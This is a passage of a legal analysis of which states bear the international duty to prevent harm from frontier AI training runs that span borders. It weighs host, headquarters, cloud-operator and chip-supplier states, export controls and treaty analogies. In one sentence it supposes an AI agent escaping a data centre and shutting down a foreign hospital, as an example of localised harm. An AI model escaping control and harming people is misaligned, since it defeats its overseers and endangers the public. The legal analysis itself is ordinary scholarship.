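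Leading companies already train models in more than one building, but disclose little about it. Google told the trade publication DCD that it had trained Gemini Ultra, its largest early Gemini model, at multiple sites, but would not say how many. According to Epoch AI, it later split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has gone further by building permanent links between sites. Its data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, GeekWire reported, and in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* a manager describes a network of sites that supports a single training job.

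None of these accounts describes a frontier run that crossed a national border, though Google has disclosed too little to rule one out. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can find enough power for it, because each additional site adds points of failure, complicates the engineering and requires another set of permits. Putting a site in a second country would presumably add to all of these difficulties.

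It is easier to run different stages of training in different countries than to split a single stage between them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that training has changed from one large job into several kinds of work, such as initial training on large datasets, later training on tasks, and the production of synthetic training data. A developer could do the first stage in one country, send the weights to another and finish the model there. The list of sites should cover every stage, because a government that asks only about the initial training might overlook the place where the model acquired its most dangerous abilities.

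### Training over the public internet

Some groups train models on machines that belong to many participants and communicate over ordinary internet connections. The largest example here is *Covenant-72B* (2026), which has 72 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware could join its training, whereas INTELLECT-1, an earlier project to train a 10-billion-parameter model, admitted only approved participants. Covenant-72B performed about as well as some conventionally trained models of similar size, including some from Meta's LLaMA family, but those models were far from the frontier by 2026. It is also much smaller than Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters.

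Distance still hampers training. In the experiment by Palanciyan and colleagues, the model trained on three supercomputers reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for one trained in a single place. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With two sites, training took almost 20 hours instead of less than six, and the result was even worse. The researchers concluded that the method is currently useful for combining scattered machines rather than for competing with conventional training.

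Companies do not yet train frontier models over the internet, but such training would be the hardest case for the inquiry. *Agora* (2026), a paper on open training over the internet, points out that conventional large-scale training relies on a stable pool of hardware that belongs to an operator. An open run may have no such operator to ask. If several hundred people in different countries each contributed a machine, someone trying to list the host states would have to locate every machine, and some might be behind services that hide a user's country. If each machine also held only part of the model, the weights would have no single location.

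### Developers that rent machines abroad

A developer can rent all the machines for a training run abroad, which involves another state even if the run is not split. Chinese companies have a particular reason to do this because US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Epoch AI notes that the controls generally allow Chinese customers to use such chips through cloud services in other countries.

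In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data centre there, and planned to take the finished model home. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran.

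Press reports of this kind often depend on anonymous sources, so they are better evidence that the practice exists than of where a company trained a particular model. In the Malaysian case, an outsider might have noticed little. The engineers carried the data by hand, so there was no large network transfer from China to detect, and the servers were legitimately in a Malaysian data centre. The operator would have known who its tenant was, but not necessarily what the tenant was training.

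The Carnegie Endowment describes how Gulf governments offer energy and capital to attract foreign developers. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Under that plan, the United Arab Emirates would be the host state, and the United States would be the home of both the operators and the main user. Saudi Arabia's position is more mixed, since it was one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both US and Chinese operators.

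### Common mistakes

A company may train its models outside the country where it has its headquarters. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) show how much company headquarters and the location of activities can differ across the industry as a whole. They link companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one of these activities on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position linked to its own companies and four located on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither type of link is enough to establish that a government has control.

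Cloud bills can also be misleading about where a model was trained. A cloud region is a group of data centres through which a provider sells computing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating a region as a large cluster of AI chips. The region on an invoice may be where the customer placed the order or keeps its account, while the chips that did the work are elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, designed the network between its newest AI sites so that it could allocate work among them as needed. To find the physical location, an investigator needs the operator's job records, which show the machines that ran the training.

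The third mistake is to count announced capacity as capacity in use. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with computing power equal to 39.7 million H100 chips. Stanford HAI's later figure for the whole world is 17.1 million, so TRG's figure presumably includes sites that companies had only planned. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12 per cent of the projects they studied, and for 30 per cent of those in Malaysia.

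Even delivered chips may be idle. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Someone relying on trade statistics might infer that Hong Kong had a huge computing centre. A planned data centre can still matter, because the duty of prevention covers planned activities, but a plan to build one does not by itself mean that anyone plans to train a dangerous model there.

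## Which states have a legal link to the activity: host, headquarters, operator and chip supplier

The data centre, developer, operator and chip supplier may each be linked to a different state. Under the 2001 articles, a state has a duty to prevent harm from the training run only if the run takes place in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. Identifying the state of origin therefore means checking each state's link against the criteria of territory, jurisdiction and control.

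### Territory, jurisdiction and control

Many international instruments refer only to a state's "jurisdiction or control". The International Law Commission added "territory" because it was unsure how far international law lets a state regulate activities abroad and wanted to emphasise the territorial link where one exists. It treated territory as "conclusive evidence of jurisdiction", so a state cannot escape the duty by arguing that it has no law on the activity. If several states claim authority over the same activity, the claim based on territory prevails.

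There is an exception where international law requires a state to give way to another state within its own territory. The International Law Commission's main example was a foreign ship in innocent passage, which means sailing peacefully through a country's coastal waters. If the ship causes harm, the duty falls on the flag state, where the ship is registered, and not on the coastal state. No general rule gives a data centre a similar status, even if its owner, staff and customers are all foreign.

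A state also has jurisdiction over some activities abroad. For AI, the most useful basis is nationality, since a state may make laws for its citizens and companies wherever they operate. However, it may not enforce those laws on another state's territory without permission. The headquarters state could fine a developer at home for what it did in a foreign data centre, but could not send police there unless the host agreed. The International Law Commission acknowledged that jurisdiction is sometimes the core of a dispute and did not try to resolve every conflict.

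Control here means actual power without legal authority, and it matters mainly in cases such as occupation and unlawful annexation. The International Law Commission relied on the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia. South Africa had no right to remain in Namibia, but the court held that it still had responsibilities towards other states because it physically controlled the territory. By the same reasoning, an occupying power would be the state of origin for a training run in the territory it occupied.

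A short intervention can also amount to control. Suppose an intelligence agency hacks into a foreign data centre and uses its machines for a training run. The agency's state could become the state of origin, but only if the host state showed that the intruder had effectively prevented it from exercising its jurisdiction. This would be hard to show if the host state could still have cut off the data centre's electricity.

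Neither a developer's ability to stop its own training run nor a chipmaker's ability to refuse a sale is control in this sense. In most AI cases, the outcome will depend on territory and jurisdiction.

### The host state

The host state has the strongest link because the computing takes place in its territory. It is a state of origin for the training run even if the developer and operator are foreign and the model will never be used there. It can also stop the run most directly.

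The articles contain no exception for a host state that contributes only land and power. A developer may choose a host for its cheap electricity and make every decision about the model's abilities and safeguards elsewhere, which is a good reason to give other states duties as well. But exempting the host would be dangerous, because a developer could then avoid supervision by choosing a country that took no interest in its work.

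The host state's main weakness is that it may not know a training run is taking place. Julian Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) addresses this kind of problem. Luo observes that companies selling computing can monitor some uses and restrict access, so a state could carry out its duty of due diligence by regulating them. Luo's suggested measures include identifying customers, preserving records, reporting defined kinds of high-risk activity, and suspending access in particular cases.

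The duty would still belong to the state, since Luo does not claim that international law imposes a general duty of due diligence on private providers. How much the state should require of a provider would depend on the following:

- how severe and how likely the harm is
- what is known about the risk
- how much control there is over the infrastructure
- what means are reasonably available
- how much leverage the provider has over the customer or the computing job

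On this approach, a company that rents out an entire cluster for months would face stricter rules than a reseller with a few machines.

Luo's proposal, however, was designed for "grey-zone" operations, such as influence campaigns and cyber operations that put pressure on another state without amounting to a use of force. In those cases, the customer's identity may reveal much of the risk. But a dangerous training run may have a respectable customer, and the operator may know the size of the job but nothing about what the model can do. A host state could adapt the proposal by forbidding operators to start very large jobs until the developer has given the government a risk assessment. The operator would then provide the warning and the developer the technical information.

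### The headquarters state

The headquarters state has authority over the developer and the best access to the people who understand the model. Without entering the foreign data centre, it can demand test results, question engineers, require safeguards and order the company to stop. If the developer obeys, that order can stop the training run as effectively as cutting the data centre's power.

A state can claim jurisdiction over a company based on the company's nationality. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice said that international law traditionally gives a company the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. A developer incorporated in one country but managed from another may have links to both, because the first is its state of nationality and the second has territorial authority over its managers.

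Nationality gives the headquarters state only limited jurisdiction over training abroad, however. Human-rights courts have repeatedly said that the territorial rights of other states limit a state's jurisdiction abroad. A developer may also train through a subsidiary set up in the host country, which is a separate company with the host's nationality, so the headquarters state would have to act through the parent. Doing so often works, since the parent usually employs the senior researchers and provides the money.

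The headquarters state may also have a territorial link, because a state can be a state of origin if activities "are planned" in its territory. If executives and engineers design a training run at headquarters, they arguably plan it there, even though the machines are abroad.

That reading is open to doubt. The word "planned" may only extend the duty to activities that have not started yet, in which case the relevant place is where the company intends to carry them out. In explaining the definition, the International Law Commission referred only to the state where activities "are carried out", which slightly favours this narrower reading. The broader reading would also make a multinational's home state a state of origin for every foreign factory its head office planned, which many governments would probably resist.

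A better argument is that engineers at headquarters carry out part of the activity from that state if they start the run, watch its progress, change its settings and decide which tasks the model will practise next. Similarly, someone who steers a machine by remote control operates it from the control room. On this view, both the host and the headquarters state have a territorial link, so the rule that territory prevails does not eliminate either. The argument is weaker if the developer sends its whole team to the host country and only receives reports at home.

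### The operator's state

The operator's state can also regulate its cloud companies abroad because they are its nationals. Its link to the training run is weaker than the headquarters state's because the operator provides the machines but normally does not design the model or decide what it learns. The link is weaker still if the operator uses a subsidiary incorporated in the host country.

Unlike a company that only sells equipment, an operator keeps the machines working throughout the training run, and its staff can usually see who the customer is and suspend the account. The operator's state therefore has the authority to regulate conduct that the run depends on from beginning to end. This makes it at least arguably a state of origin, especially if the company runs the site itself or schedules the work from its home country.

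The objection is that the host can regulate the same operator directly and has the better claim if the two states' orders conflict. For example, if the host requires the operator to keep its customers' identities secret, a contrary order from the operator's state will be hard to enforce at the site. The operator's state may still help where the host cannot or will not act. Its rules could cover a company's data centres in many countries, and US companies made about half of the investment in the foreign projects that Richardson and colleagues counted.

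Luo's proposal could also apply here, since it concerns the regulation of providers, and both a provider's home state and its host state can regulate it. A state that can regulate a provider does not necessarily have a duty to prevent transboundary harm, however. Luo writes of due diligence obligations "where applicable", so a government still has to establish separately that it has such an obligation.

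### The supplier state and its export rules

The supplier state has the least obvious link, but export rules for advanced chips, especially those of the United States, can continue to apply long after the sale. Without such rules, selling chips for a data centre would seem similar to selling steel for a dam, which does not normally make a country responsible for the dam.

#### How export rules follow a chip

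An ordinary export licence governs a shipment out of the country. US rules also govern later shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, according to Compute Law Blog (2026). Under the "foreign direct product rule", the rules can cover goods made abroad with US software, technology or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan may therefore need a US licence before a company can move it from Singapore to Malaysia.

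Some US export controls on chips depend on who receives the chip. One of them requires a licence for any destination outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of a group of countries that includes China, according to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*. This requirement dates from November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, issued guidance on it on 31 May 2026.

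The guidance responded to a case where the headquarters, host and supplier states were all different. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain advanced Nvidia chips without the necessary licences.

However, a foreign developer can rent chips over the internet instead of receiving them. In November 2026 the US government issued an interim rule on remote access, which is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) and *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) both describe China as the target. Some licences already dealt with remote users. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* describes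 a certification for certain chip exports to China and Macau that covers people with remote access as well as direct recipients.

The United States once planned to control the models themselves as well. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights are not published). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the controls were initially to cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. They would also have applied to certain weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology. A foreign company that trained a model outside the United States could therefore have needed US permission to send the weights to another country.

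In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but it remained interested in foreign training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS warned at the same time about the possible consequences of letting US chips be used to train or run Chinese models.

#### Whether this is jurisdiction or only leverage

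The state that supplies the chips is arguably a state of origin, because jurisdiction is defined to cover activities that international law authorises a state to regulate. A state that decides who may use a chip in a foreign data centre regulates part of what happens there. If it can lawfully do this to protect its own security, it could presumably also do so to protect other countries.

Under the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), a state is responsible if it fails to take all the measures within its power to prevent significant harm. This passage concerns how much a state must do once it has the duty to prevent harm. Supporters of a duty for the chip-supplying state might cite it because that state can refuse a licence, but the passage does not give the duty to every state that could help.

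However, export officials mainly decide who may have access to the chips and do not ordinarily examine whether a particular model is safe. They may know the buyer but not the developer who later rents the machines. The supplier also has most of its influence before delivery, because chips already delivered will keep working if it stops selling new ones.

Chips that companies obtained without the required licence show how uncertain this influence is. According to Hogan Lovells, the May 2026 guidance says that data centres that may have such chips do not, "until further notice", have to stop using them. This wording suggests that BIS thinks it could order them to stop. BIS could not send officials to switch off the machines, so to enforce such an order it would have to rely on penalties, the company's interests in the United States or the host's cooperation.

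It is also disputed whether international law allows export rules to reach this far. People and companies have nationalities, but it is much less clear that goods do. In 1982, when the United States tried to stop foreign companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Communities objected that goods and technology have no nationality. A state's claim to authority in its own regulations does not prove that international law recognises that authority.

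Treating every state that supplies chips as a state of origin would make the category much less useful, because the United States and Taiwan would then qualify for almost every frontier training run, however little they knew about it.

Whether a state that supplies chips has jurisdiction over a training run depends on what its export rule regulates. Selling chips or licensing their shipment gives the state leverage but does not put the later training run under its jurisdiction. A rule on remote access comes closer because it governs who may use the machines while they are running. The case for jurisdiction would be strongest if the rule required the state's permission for the training itself or controlled the resulting weights, provided international law allowed such a rule. Even then, the state's duty should be limited to the decisions it can make, such as whether to grant a licence and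 on what conditions.

### Whether power over the source of harm is enough

Human-rights courts have disagreed on the related question of whether a state with power over the source of harm owes duties to victims in other countries.

Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about environmental damage in the Caribbean. In its 2017 advisory opinion, the court said that when environmental damage crosses a border and violates people's rights, the victims are under the jurisdiction of the state of origin if an act in its territory caused the violation. It reasoned that this state has "effective control" over the activities and can prevent the harm.

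The court said, however, that jurisdiction outside a state's territory is exceptional and is restricted by other states' sovereignty. It also rejected the idea that a regional environmental treaty automatically extends its members' human-rights jurisdiction to the whole area the treaty covers.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child relied on this opinion in *Sacchi*, a complaint about climate change. According to GNHRE's *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 29*, the committee accepted that, to establish jurisdiction, it was enough that the state could reasonably have foreseen the alleged harm.

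The European Court of Human Rights took a much narrower view of jurisdiction in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Young people in Portugal had complained about the effects of greenhouse gas emissions from Portugal and many other countries. The court accepted that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territories and that those emissions have some causal connection with harm abroad, but it held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over the applicants. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state normally has jurisdiction outside its territory only if it controls an area or the victims themselves, and control over the victims' "interests" is not enough.

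The court feared that a broader test would have no clear limit, since almost anyone harmed by climate change could then come under the jurisdiction of any member state. Rocha, writing for Verfassungsblog, calls the outcome "an odd result", because a state can be responsible for harmful conduct under general international law and still lack jurisdiction under the convention. Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) notes that the court also rejected the argument that a state has jurisdiction merely because it can affect people's rights abroad. That reasoning would count against finding that a supplier state has jurisdiction if its only link was its ability to withhold chips.

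It is uncertain how the European Court would decide a case about AI. It limited its decision to climate change and left open "more localised transboundary environmental harm". It also stressed that greenhouse gases come from basic activities such as housing and farming and cannot generally be traced to particular installations. A frontier training run takes place at a small number of identifiable sites, which makes it more like a factory. But the court was also concerned that the effects of emissions are diffuse and hard to predict, and the effects of a widely used model may be too.

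The facts of the harm could therefore be decisive. In her GNHRE commentary, Hannah Brænden imagined a factory that pollutes a river and kills people in the neighbouring country, and argued that the victims should be able to bring a case against the factory's state. An agent that escapes from one data centre and shuts down one foreign hospital would be fairly similar, whereas a gradual worldwide increase in cybercrime would be more like climate change.

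In 2025, the International Court of Justice confirmed that a human-rights treaty can bind a state that exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. It did not settle the disagreement, because it said it did not need to decide when this happens and that the answer depends on each treaty. It also emphasised that the scope of human-rights treaties is distinct from that of customary law.

Under most human-rights treaties, the victim must be within the state's jurisdiction, but under the 2001 articles the hazardous activity must be. The European Court of Human Rights has noted that the articles separate an activity under one state's jurisdiction from its effects under another's. A host state therefore cannot use *Duarte Agostinho* to deny that it is a state of origin. The victims might be unable to sue it in Strasbourg, but their government could still demand that it fulfil its duty of prevention.

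The Inter-American Court's reasoning also helps somewhat in comparing the four states, though its "effective control" is broader than the idea of control in the 2001 articles. The host state clearly has power to prevent harm from the training run. The headquarters state often has as much power in practice, although the court's test concerned activities in a state's territory or under its jurisdiction. The operator's state has some power, and the chip supplier's state usually has little once the chips are in place.

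### Ships, satellites and the high seas

A few data centres could be in places where no state has territorial authority. On the high seas, a ship's flag state has jurisdiction, so it would be the state of origin for a training run on board. A coastal state would be the state of origin if the ship operated as a floating data centre at anchor in its waters, because the ship would no longer be passing through.

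In an exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state has only certain powers, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives it jurisdiction over artificial islands and some other installations. It would therefore have a strong claim to be the state of origin for computing on a fixed platform. Where several states have compatible powers in the same area, the International Law Commission gave the duty to prevent transboundary harm to the state with authority over the activity.

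The 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the state that registered it. If engineers in another country direct a training run on the satellite, that country may also have a legal link, for the same reason as a headquarters state whose staff direct a run abroad.

A proposed EU directive on the high seas contains a useful definition for such cases. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)173* (2025) defines "activities under jurisdiction or control" as those over which a member state "can, in accordance with international law, exercise its competence or authority". The definition covers both public and private entities. The word "can" suggests that a state has jurisdiction even if it has never used its authority, so a government could not avoid its responsibilities by declining to regulate its companies.

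Applied to AI, this definition would clearly support including the headquarters state, and probably the operator's state. It would support including the chip supplier's state only if that state's export rules were lawful under international law. However, the definition is only modest evidence of what the same words mean in the 2001 articles. The directive would mainly apply where no host state has territorial authority, and the definition does not mention control without legal authority. The directive is also a proposal to implement a treaty on marine biodiversity, and even if adopted it would bind only EU members.

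A state can also agree to limit its authority within its own territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised that a state's jurisdiction can extend into another state's territory with that state's consent. If a host gave a foreign government full authority over a data centre by treaty, it could argue that the foreign government was the state of origin, as with the ship in innocent passage. An agreement that only protected the stored data from searches would support that argument much less, since the host would keep its authority over the building and what happened inside.

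### One training run and four states

Suppose a developer incorporated and managed in state A wants to train a frontier model. It rents 50,000 chips for 70 days at a data centre in state B. A company from state C operates the data centre, and the chips come from state D. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold in the abandoned US rule on weights.

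| State | Link to the training run | What the state can do | Is it a state of origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (headquarters) | Authority over the developer, and perhaps territory if staff direct the run from A | Demand test results, require safeguards or forbid the run | Probably |
| B (host) | Territory | Inspect the site, make the operator report the job or cut off the power | Yes |
| C (operator) | Authority over the operator | Require the operator to identify the customer, keep records or suspend access | Arguably |
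| D (chip supplier) | Export rules, if they still apply to the chips | Refuse a licence or restrict who uses the chips | Usually not |

B is the easiest case. It must take appropriate measures even if its officials believe they have approved an ordinary commercial building. To find out what the model might do, B will probably need information that the developer keeps in A. It can ask the developer for that information through the operator, and tell the operator not to start the job until B receives an answer.

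A cannot leave everything to B, because A has authority over the developer. If the developer's engineers supervise the run from offices in A, they are also carrying out part of the activity there. If the whole team instead flew to B with the training data on hard drives, as the Chinese engineers in Malaysia reportedly did, A's territorial link would be weaker, but A could still regulate the developer as one of its own companies.

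C's link to the training run depends on how the operator has organised its business. If the company from C runs the data centre itself, C can regulate its conduct directly. If a subsidiary incorporated in B runs it and the parent in C only receives the profits, C's link is much weaker.

If D sold the chips without lasting conditions, it has only leverage. Its position changes if its rules require developers from A to get a licence before using the chips remotely, and the developer applies for one. D would then have to decide whether to let this developer use these machines, and might learn the purpose and size of the run from the application. If international law allows D to impose this requirement, D plausibly has a duty to consider the danger to other countries before it grants the licence. It would still have no authority to inspect the data centre in B.

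The answers could change if B's government lost control of the site. If D's army occupied the area and took over the data centre, D would have control in the sense of the 2001 articles and would become the state of origin, whether or not the occupation was lawful and wherever the chips came from.

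## When several states are the origin at once

A single training run can have more than one state of origin, such as the host state and the headquarters state. If the developer uses data centres in three countries, there are three host states. It then matters whether all these states must act or action by one relieves the others of the duty.

The International Law Commission seems to have given two different answers. In paragraph 8 of its commentary on Article 1, it wrote that where jurisdictions compete, the one based on territory "prevails". In paragraph 12, it wrote that states with concurrent jurisdiction (lawful authority over the same activity) must comply "individually and, when appropriate, jointly". A headquarters state trying to avoid the duty would cite paragraph 8, and a host state seeking help would cite paragraph 12.

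### Whether territory excludes the other states

One way to reconcile paragraphs 8 and 12 is to apply paragraph 8 only when a company cannot meet two states' demands at the same time. For example, if the host state ordered an operator to delete records that the headquarters state wanted to preserve, the host state's order would take precedence at the site. If the demands were compatible, paragraph 12 would apply and both states would have to act.

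The wording of the commentary gives this reading some support. The International Law Commission expressly released the coastal state from the duty when a foreign ship is in innocent passage, but it wrote no similar exception for a state whose companies work abroad.

On a stricter reading, territorial jurisdiction excludes states with weaker links. Authority based on nationality would then matter only in places such as the high seas, where no state has territory. Paragraph 12 would cover states with equally strong claims, such as three host states. The Commission's description of territorial jurisdiction as "the dominant criterion" supports this reading. So does Article 2, which defines the state of origin in the singular but the affected state as "the State or States". For AI, the headquarters state would not be a state of origin unless the developer's staff directed the run from there, which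 would give it a territorial link of its own. If it were excluded, the duty might fall only on a host state that knows very little about the model.

A third possibility is to divide the duty by subject, by analogy with paragraph 11, the rule for places such as exclusive economic zones where several states have compatible powers. The host state could answer for the security of the data centre, and the headquarters state for the design and testing of the model. This matches what each state can do. However, a treaty divides powers at sea, and no treaty divides them for training runs, so each state might assume that the other was responsible for a danger such as the theft of weights.

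The first reading is the most convincing because it gives both paragraphs a purpose and does not let a state with real authority ignore the risk. But the choice of reading makes no difference when several host states share a run. Each has a territorial claim, so paragraph 8 cannot rank them, and paragraph 12 requires all of them to comply.

The commentary does not explain when joint compliance is "appropriate". A sensible test would be whether any of the states could assess the risk properly on its own. In a split run, often none of them could, because each host can inspect only its own machines, while the developer sees the whole project.

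### How treaties deal with shared activities

#### Pipelines and power lines

The Espoo Convention of 1991, a mainly European treaty on assessing cross-border environmental impacts, expressly allows for several states of origin. It defines the "Party of origin" as the "Party or Parties" under whose jurisdiction an activity is to take place.

The Nord Stream gas pipelines run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany, through Finnish, Swedish and Danish waters. CCB (2009), a coalition of environmental groups, names all five countries as the parties of origin that gave notice of the project. Russia had not ratified the convention but agreed to apply it, as UiT's *The Nord Stream Pipelines through the Lens of Law and Geopolitics* notes. Finland and Sweden counted as parties of origin even though their links to the project were weaker than those of Russia and Germany. According to Langlet's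 *Nord Stream, the Environment and the Law*, the pipelines come ashore in Russia and Germany but cross only the exclusive economic zones of Finland and Sweden, where those states have limited powers.

A state on the route could also suffer harm from the sections in its neighbours' waters. When the company planned to extend the system, Russia sent its *Notification in accordance with Article 3 of the Convention* to eight Baltic states, including the four others on the route. Nord Stream lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland as also taking part in the consultations on the original pipelines, although it did not need their permission. The European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Environmental Impact Assessment Procedure* (2013) recommends that parties of origin notify one another, set up a coordinating body and have the developer prepare a joint report on the whole project.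 The Nord Stream countries voluntarily produced joint documentation of this kind alongside their national reports.

The whole project needs to be assessed because its total effect may be significant even if each country's section seems harmless. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this reasoning in *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009). A company wanted to build a power line with 7.4 kilometres in Austria and about 41 kilometres in Italy. EU law required an assessment for lines of this type longer than 15 kilometres, and the provincial government in Austria decided its section was too short to need one. The court held that Austria had to require an assessment because the length of the entire line counted. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the law by dividing a project at the border.

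This is a useful precedent for a split training run, but it interprets an EU directive, and the Espoo Convention also has limits. The convention's duty to notify covers listed activities such as oil refineries and large power stations, but not AI training. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. A developer can also move computing between sites during a run, whereas a pipeline has a fixed route.

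Nord Stream AG, the company behind the pipelines, had its headquarters and control centre in Zug, Switzerland, but Switzerland was not one of the five parties of origin. Much of the danger from a pipeline depends on its route, so the states on that route can examine the main risks. With a frontier model, leaving out the headquarters state would be a more serious loss, because the people who best understand the danger may work there.

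Langlet observes that a state can influence an entire pipeline if the line enters its territorial waters, because the technical design tends to be the same throughout. A training run likewise produces one model, so if a host with a small share insisted on a safety test before allowing the job to start, the results would be useful to every other host.

#### Space launches

In space law, the 1972 Liability Convention defines a "launching State" as one that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states launch an object together, they are jointly and severally liable for any damage it causes, so a victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. The state that pays can then recover contributions from the others.

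The rule protects a country hit by debris that cannot tell whether the rocket, the satellite or the launch site was at fault. The country does not have to find out, because liability for damage on the ground does not depend on fault. The only formal claim under the convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. The satellite had a single launching state, so no claim has yet tested the rule on joint liability.

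The state that hosts a training run resembles a state that provides territory for a launch, and the headquarters state loosely resembles a state that procures one. The second comparison is loose because lawyers disagree about whether a state "procures" a launch when one of its private companies buys it.

The larger difficulty is that this convention mainly determines who pays after an accident, while the law on prevention has to identify who must act beforehand. States also accepted strict liability for space objects by treaty but have not done so for AI. If a host with 5 per cent of the computing could owe all the damages, it might refuse to host the work or avoid asking what the work was.

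The 1975 Registration Convention, a related treaty, contains a more suitable rule. States that launch a space object together must choose one of them to register it. States that share a training run could similarly choose one government to coordinate the assessment, without releasing the others from their duties.

#### Deep-sea mining

In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained that a private company that wants to mine the international seabed needs its state of nationality to sponsor it. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that other state must sponsor it too. "Control" here means control over a company, unlike in the 2001 articles.

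Sponsorship is necessary because the law of the sea treaty binds states, not companies. The sponsoring state commits to using its own legal system to make the company obey the treaty's rules. The treaty does not require any state to sponsor a company, so a government that sponsors one has deliberately accepted this responsibility.

ITLOS (2011) states in a press release that several sponsors are jointly and severally liable unless the seabed regulations provide otherwise, but that a sponsor is not liable for the company's failures if it has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance. Due diligence therefore matters more under this rule than under the one for space debris.

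The model could help identify the headquarters state when a developer is incorporated in one country but its real owners are in another. Requiring both states to take part would make it harder for developers to avoid supervision by registering in a lenient country.

AI development has no step at which a state must act as sponsor. Nobody may mine the international seabed without a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which can refuse a company that has no state sponsor. A developer needs no international permission to train a model, and its home government may never have made any decision about the training run. The host state already has territorial authority over the run, but no state has such authority over the international seabed.

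#### Activities on the high seas

The United Nations agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction makes the party with "jurisdiction or control" over an activity responsible for assessing it. That party must complete any necessary assessment before authorising the activity, and it alone decides whether the activity may proceed. Parties may assess activities jointly, which the agreement recommends particularly for activities under the jurisdiction or control of small island states.

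The agreement adds outside scrutiny to this national decision. If a party decides that no assessment is necessary, another party has 40 days to register its views. A Scientific and Technical Body can comment on draft reports and make recommendations, which the deciding party must consider but need not follow. Governments wanted to protect an area that belongs to no state without giving an international body a veto over their activities. The agreement also requires an initial screening if the effects of an activity are unknown or poorly understood, which would be a sensible rule for frontier AI.

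However, the high-seas agreement does not solve the problem of several states of origin, because it makes joint assessment optional and does not specify what happens if two parties have jurisdiction over an activity and only one wants to allow it. For AI, no treaty requires a scientific body to review national assessments. Such a body would also need access to commercially sensitive information about the model, whereas the agreement does not require parties to disclose confidential information.

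### When several states fail to prevent the same harm

In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice considered how to hold states responsible for harm that many of them had contributed to. Some governments had argued that private companies caused much of the pollution and that so many states were involved that nobody could assign responsibility.

The court rejected both arguments. A state is responsible for its own failure to exercise due diligence in regulating a private company, not for the company's emissions themselves. An injured state may bring a separate claim against each state that has committed a wrongful act.

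For AI, this means three hosts could each breach their duty in a different way. One might have no law on large training runs, another might fail to enforce the law it has, and the third might ignore a warning from its own inspectors. None of them could use the others' carelessness as a defence. The court was discussing climate change, but it based this part of its reasoning on the general rules of state responsibility. It relied partly on its 2022 judgment on armed activities in the Congo, where it had said that responsibility for an injury with several causes should sometimes be divided among those who caused it.

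Dividing responsibility would be much harder for AI than for greenhouse gas emissions. The court noted that scientists can determine each state's total current and historical contribution to global emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide also has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from.

Nobody has agreed on a similar measure for a state's share of the risk from a model. A state's share of the computing work, the obvious candidate, can be misleading. If every site in a training run holds a full copy of the weights, a thief who breaks into the smallest site gets the entire model. A short final stage of training might also give the model its most dangerous ability while using only 2 per cent of the computing. The total risk is uncertain too. Tran describes both the probability and the severity of AI risks as indeterminate.

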